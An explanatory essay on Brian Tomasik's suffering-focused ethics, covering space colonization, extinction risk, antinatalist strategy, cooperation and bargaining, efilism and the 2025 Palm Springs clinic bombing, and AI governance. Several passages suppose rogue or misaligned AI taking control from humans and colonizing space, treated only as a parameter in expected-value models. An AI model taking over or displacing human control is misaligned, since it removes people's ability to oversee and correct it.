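Humans might be kinder than whoever would otherwise settle our part of the universe. Tomasik explores this possibility with a simple model, in which colonization by aliens causes 1 unit of suffering and colonization guided by human values causes 0.5. Q is the probability that a rogue AI or evolutionary competition displaces human values on Earth, in which case Earth's colonizers also cause 1 unit. P is the probability that aliens will colonize the region later if we don't.

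Expected suffering if Earth colonizes: Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5Q

Expected suffering if it doesn't: P

Colonization from Earth is better only if P > 0.5 + 0.5Q, so P must exceed 0.75 when Q is 0.5. Tomasik suspects that Q is higher than 0.5, and if it is 0.9, P must exceed 0.95. He finds it hard to be that confident about aliens when we have seen no sign of any, though he mentions an argument that later colonizers are quite likely.

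The threshold for P is much lower, at 28 percent, if human values would cause only 0.1 units of suffering and had an 80 percent chance of keeping control. But the model assumes that late alien colonizers could reach everything we could, whereas a civilization that starts millions or billions of years after us would reach less.

Tomasik also considers a case where rogue AIs cause a different amount of suffering than aliens do, assuming that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control of their AI. If Q is 0.5, P must exceed 50 percent even if rogue AIs cause no suffering.

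Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that pessimists about human space colonization should become less opposed to human survival, because aliens would probably share fewer of our values. How much less opposed they should be depends on the assumed gap between 1 and 0.5. Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, suggests that civilizations run by humans, AIs or aliens may converge on a similar, highly optimized future. If they do, the gap disappears and there is little reason for humans to colonize space before aliens do.

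### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Tomasik's views on extinction have changed. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), he argued that even pure negative utilitarians might want to prevent catastrophes such as nuclear war, because most catastrophes would leave survivors, who might be more hostile to one another. He noted that countries had built nuclear weapons in response to war and rivalry, and feared that conflict would likewise push governments into a reckless race to build AGI. He guessed that such a race could make the future 10 percent or even 1,000 percent worse.

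In a note added in July 2015, Tomasik withdrew his support for reducing extinction risks from causes other than AGI. He had become less hopeful because some threats, such as malicious biotechnology, seemed fairly likely to kill everyone compared with their chance of merely causing chaos.

Suppose a catastrophe causes extinction with probability e, and otherwise increases future suffering by a fraction w. Preventing it reduces expected future suffering only if (1 − e)(1 + w) > 1. In a 2008 survey that Tomasik cites, the median estimates for nuclear war were a 30 percent chance of more than a million deaths and a 1 percent chance of extinction. Dividing the second by the first makes e one in 30, so w must exceed 3.4 percent. For an engineered pandemic, the extinction estimate was 2 percent, which makes e one in 15, so w must exceed 7.1 percent. Suppose also that either catastrophe would raise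 the chance of an AGI race by 10 percentage points, and that a race would increase future suffering by 50 percent. Then w is 5 percent, which is enough to favor preventing the war but not the pandemic. Dividing survey medians is crude, and the calculation ignores the victims' own suffering and the value of their lives, which on most moral views are decisive reasons to prevent both catastrophes.

Tomasik never recommended causing or supporting catastrophes. He wrote in 2013 that people should not support them even if they turned out to reduce suffering, because so many others care deeply about preventing them.

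Tomasik treats extinction caused by AGI differently from other extinction risks because he thinks most AGIs would colonize space anyway. Preventing an AI takeover doesn't make colonization much more likely, but it can affect who colonizes. He therefore preferred AGI safety research to work on the safety of biotechnology or nanotechnology. But if human-controlled and rogue AI would cause nearly equal amounts of suffering, as his 52 percent estimate suggests, most of the benefit must come from reducing the suffering either kind causes. Tomasik stated these priorities more than ten years ago, and he called the question "quite unsettled" at the time.

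Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the case for preventing catastrophes is stronger than the 2015 note allows, because a collapse could end a period of unusual moral progress and work against extinction often promotes peace and cooperation. They estimate that preventing lesser catastrophes has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction. If the same ratio held for someone who thinks survival increases suffering, the benefit of preventing lesser catastrophes would offset only half the harm of preventing extinction. Even after adding the possible benefits of relieving existing suffering and forestalling colonization by aliens, they conclude that targeted work against extinction looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral" on the most skeptical view they consider. The exception is misaligned AI, which they think is probably good to prevent even on that view.

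Suffering reducers can also promote peace and cooperation directly, which Tomasik already preferred in 2013. People who value survival may find much of that work worthwhile too. MacAskill's *Better Futures* presents improving the future as a complement to preventing extinction.

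## Why the essay recommends cooperation

People would keep having children even if nearly everyone became an antinatalist. In the essay, Tomasik supposes that campaigners somehow convince 99 percent of humanity. The other 1 percent would continue to reproduce and would pass on their genes and their worldview. With 8 billion people alive, that remainder is 80 million. If their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, they would reach 8 billion again after:

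ln(100) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 463 years

At 2 percent growth a year, the population would recover in about 233 years. The campaign would have reduced the human population for a few centuries and, by Tomasik's figures, increased the number of insects during that time.

The calculation assumes that the descendants of the 1 percent share their ancestors' attitude to having children. But people inherit opinions less reliably than eye color, and campaigners who had persuaded over 99 percent of one generation could presumably persuade some of the next. Growth of 1 percent a year multiplies a population by about 1.35 over a 30-year generation, so the population would stop growing if 26 percent of each new generation chose to have no children and the rest carried on as before. Tomasik could reply that the holdouts are the people least open to the argument and that their children will tend to resemble them.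 He also thinks the biological drive to reproduce is too strong for ethics to overcome. In any case, antinatalism is much too unpopular for campaigners to persuade a quarter of any generation.

### The practical advice

Tomasik understands why antinatalists get angry. He too finds it hard to see why other people don't care more about extreme suffering. But he thinks outsiders can easily dismiss an angry or jaded message, and that calm philosophical argument will persuade more of them. He cites no research on persuasion, so this is a judgment, though a fairly safe one.

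Tomasik still wants antinatalists to question, in debate, whether creating life is good. But he thinks lobbying for the elimination of humanity will fail in "a world full of people who love life". He suggests three more achievable goals: researching humane slaughter of fish, opposing habitat conservation, and spreading concern for preventing extreme suffering. Humane slaughter is the easiest to defend, since people can want fish to die quickly without giving up eating them or accepting any theory about birth. Tomasik expects people who are more aware of suffering to be more cautious about creating beings who may suffer unbearably, so spreading concern about extreme suffering might also help antinatalism.

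This helps explain why Tomasik welcomes a movement whose main activity might do more harm than good to animals. Antinatalists already accept that excruciating suffering casts doubt on the common belief that life is a blessing. He hopes more of them will join negative utilitarians and other suffering-focused altruists in comparing the effects of different policies. He would have much less reason to welcome the movement if antinatalists cared only about human births.

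### Why not fight space colonization?

The essay has only a few sentences on cooperation. Tomasik gives the fuller argument in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, where he asks why people who expect space colonization to cause enormous suffering shouldn't try to stop it. He thinks only extreme measures could stop everyone from developing the technology. Those who keep developing it will eventually hold most of the world's power, and they will mostly be people who want to build AI and settle space.

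Suffering reducers who fight the supporters of space colonization are very unlikely to win completely. Tomasik would rather offer a deal in which suffering reducers accept colonization and its supporters accept safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife and not running simulations in which beings suffer. The deal would also help if colonization turned out to reduce suffering.

Tomasik credits Carl Shulman with encouraging him to discuss cooperation. He resisted the idea at first but eventually decided that Shulman was right.

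Part of the argument comes from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting scores higher in a single round, but over ten rounds against someone who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, constant defection earns 5 + 9 = 14 points, while constant cooperation earns 30.

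The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments between strategies for the repeated game, and Tomasik notes that the most successful were "nice", meaning they never defected first. He thinks competing value systems are in a similar position because they repeatedly choose what to fund and which policies to support. He therefore recommends that suffering reducers start by cooperating and temporarily withdraw their help only if the other side makes no move to cooperate. He concedes that the race to build the first AGI is a one-shot dilemma, although the steps leading up to it are not.

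Tomasik also fears that "suffering reducers" could become a despised group. Nazi atrocities made eugenics more taboo than it would otherwise have been, and critics link opponents of technology with the Unabomber. Suffering reducers have a lot of goodwill to lose, since most people already want to prevent suffering.

### A compromise in numbers

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two factions racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to reduce wild-animal suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each faction scores complete victory as 100 and defeat as 0. If they are equally strong, fighting gives each an expected score of 50.

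The welfarists could instead offer to remove 60 percent of suffering wild animals while keeping some of every species. They would start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need. Tomasik supposes that each side might value this arrangement at 60, which is better than an even chance of everything or nothing.

He then gives the ecologists an 80 percent chance of winning. If the welfarists' score is W, he assumes that the ecologists' score, E, can be at most:

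E = 100 − W²/100

Fighting would give the welfarists an expected 20 and the ecologists 80. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from a deal, maximizes the product of the two sides' improvements:

(W − 20)(E − 80)

Substituting for E and setting the derivative to zero gives 3W² − 40W − 2,000 = 0, so W is 33.3 and E is 88.9. Tomasik gets about 34 and 88 from a table that goes up in steps of two. Both factions do better than they would by fighting, and the weaker one gains more.

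These gains exist because the ecologists lose very little by meeting the welfarists' first demands. If the two sides' values were exactly opposed, so that E = 100 − W, no deal could leave both sides better off than the odds of 80 to 20. Some agents might also prefer to gamble. For an agent who values resources in proportion to the square of their amount, a 50 percent chance of everything is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

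### What can a small group offer?

Under Tomasik's formula, even a small faction can gain a lot from bargaining. If the welfarists had only a 1 percent chance of winning, they would get about 6.1 points, six times what they could expect by fighting, and the ecologists would get 99.6 instead of an expected 99. But a faction with no chance of winning gets nothing, because nobody has a reason to bargain with it. Tomasik admits that bargains reflect power rather than fairness. Animals have no bargaining power, so they depend entirely on the people who take their side.

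Antinatalists may have little bargaining power. A few thousand campaigners can hardly punish a government or an AI company, whereas the players in Axelrod's tournaments could all retaliate equally. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* raises a similar doubt about whether a small group can steer a technology driven by economic and strategic pressures. Deals also need enforcement, and a faction that had won complete control could break its promises. Tomasik calls this an urgent subject for research.

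Some trades are possible today. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2008 that charities on opposite sides of gun control could take some of the money they spend offsetting each other and give it to a cause both support. Antinatalist and pronatalist groups could do the same to fund treatments for diseases that kill newborns painfully. Tomasik suspects that such deals are rare because each side overestimates its own effectiveness, or because donors want to show which side they are on.

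A small group's best asset is probably that most people already agree with part of its message. Antinatalists can try to persuade people to avoid needless cruelty without offering anything in return, and this works best if people like them. The essay's advice to stay calm would therefore make sense even if antinatalists had nothing to bargain with.

### Is the cooperation sincere?

Tomasik's case for cooperation is mostly strategic. He says compromise matters "even when you don't care in the slightest" about the other side's goals. His *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) recommends helping groups with different values when this requires little sacrifice, unless they prove uncooperative. A potential ally might wonder what will happen once suffering reducers are strong enough to manage alone.

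The essay recommends cooperation partly because of reputation, since a group known for abandoning its partners will struggle to find new ones. Tomasik also gives some weight to moral reflection. He thinks that if suffering deserves the priority he gives it, people who had considered every argument in ideal conditions could come to see this. That is a reason to value open discussion for its own sake, and to persuade people with evidence and thought experiments rather than deceptive images or smears.

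Tomasik's advice to oppose habitat conservation fits badly with his case for cooperation. Many environmentalists care about wild places as deeply as antinatalists care about suffering, and they are far more numerous. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik warns that direct action on a disputed question can merely cancel out the other side's efforts, and that talking is sometimes better for everyone. People with different values lobby against each other all the time, and this is not always a betrayal. But a campaign against nature reserves is an odd first move for someone who wants to be "nice" in Axelrod's sense, and it risks the public hostility that Tomasik fears. It is also a gamble, because the effect of habitat loss on small animals is so uncertain. Negotiating with environmentalists over which animals and places matter most to them, as the imaginary welfarists do, would be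 more consistent with his advice on cooperation.

### Vinding's suspicious convergence

Vinding doubts that campaigning against births is among the best ways to reduce suffering. Different goals seldom have the same best means, so anyone who claims that they do needs good evidence. Vinding takes this idea of "suspicious convergence" from a 2016 essay by Gregory Lewis, in which a man called Oliver concludes that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver declares that donating to the opera is best for that too.

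Antinatalists who say that preventing human births is the best way to reduce all suffering are in Oliver's position. Vinding complains that Benatar counts the animals that suffer when people destroy their habitat, but not the animal births that habitat loss prevents. He accepts that antinatalists may improve the long-term future by drawing attention to suffering. But they could do many other things, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the cause they already had turned out to be the best.

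The argument is a reason for antinatalists to look for alternatives, but it doesn't show that any alternative is better. Some people may also be unusually good at arguing about procreation and not very good at anything else. Still, Vinding's point is hard to dismiss when it's unclear whether the effect on animals is good or bad.

Tomasik recommends open-ended research into how best to reduce suffering, focused more on avoiding the worst outcomes than on creating futures nearly free of suffering. He also recommends cooperation, partly because conflict is one of the main ways the worst outcomes could happen. He suggests that antinatalists defend antinatalism for wild animals, since so many of these animals suffer and die young.

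This last suggestion invites some of the same suspicion, because it lets antinatalists keep their favorite idea by applying it to a new group. It also raises a difficulty that human antinatalism can avoid, since a person can hear the arguments and decide not to have children, whereas humans would have to decide for a frog.

### Efilism and nonviolence

Efilists think it would be better if all sentient life ceased. Their name comes from "life" spelled backward, and Baumgartner's *Killing for Nothing* (2025) traces it to a YouTuber known as Inmendham. Promortalists go further and hold that it is better for sentient beings to die sooner, whether or not they choose to. Les Knight of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has called efilism "human hubris", and Benatar has similarly criticized people who want to end animal suffering by force.

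An attack on a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 killed the attacker, a self-described promortalist, and injured four other people. Inmendham denounced the attack the next day, according to The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025). Benatar later restated his opposition to violence.

Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* reports that most antinatalists reject violence and think that childlessness must be voluntary. Efilists are more divided. Baxter (2025), in *Was ‘efilism’ the extreme ideology behind the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing?*, reports that Reddit closed an efilist forum with more than 12,000 members. A replacement soon appeared with a notice that its philosophy did not encourage violence against others. Within hours, someone there posted directions to a new forum that called for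 the rapid extinction of all life that suffers.

Benatar rejects promortalism on principle. He thinks that death, unlike never existing, is a serious harm, and that killing people violates their right to decide for themselves when continued life has become worse than death. He even defends a legal right to have children, because he thinks the law should permit some immoral acts, as it does with some kinds of speech.

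Benatar is not a utilitarian, so these reasons won't satisfy someone whose only aim is to minimize suffering, but Tomasik's argument for cooperation may. He argues that violence fails even as a way of reducing suffering, because it hurts its victims, can't stop the rest of humanity from having children and turns people against the cause. This argument relies on predictions about consequences, so anyone who wants to rule out violence regardless of those predictions needs something like the rights Benatar defends.

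### Suffering-focused AI governance

Some suffering reducers now try to improve AI policy from within. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes checking whether policies that governments already consider for other reasons, such as national security or economic stability, would also reduce suffering. Where they wouldn't, advocates could suggest changes. Many of the measures are familiar, including better monitoring of AI systems, restrictions on their use and international cooperation. Supporters of these policies don't have to agree that suffering matters more than anything else, since almost every moral theory counts it as bad.

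*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* adds that making AI follow society's present values would not be enough, because those values neglect much suffering and powerful AI could make the neglect permanent. The paper recommends that governments and developers assess how AI systems affect suffering and keep those systems under responsible human control.

Specific proposals already exist for animals. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart points out that a European Union treaty requires full regard for the welfare of animals as "sentient beings" in policies on technological development. Stewart would amend the EU's AI Act to match by making animal protection one of its core values, adding animals to its mandatory risk assessments and banning AI systems that directly inflict suffering on them. A legislator could vote for these changes without having any view on whether people should have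 children.

Such efforts have achieved little so far. Stewart and a colleague, Ronen Bar, found that intergovernmental frameworks for AI systematically leave out animals' interests. Stewart knows of only one country, Serbia, whose national guidelines mention concern for animals' wellbeing. Those guidelines, from 2023, state that developers must build AI systems "in harmony" with animals' wellbeing.
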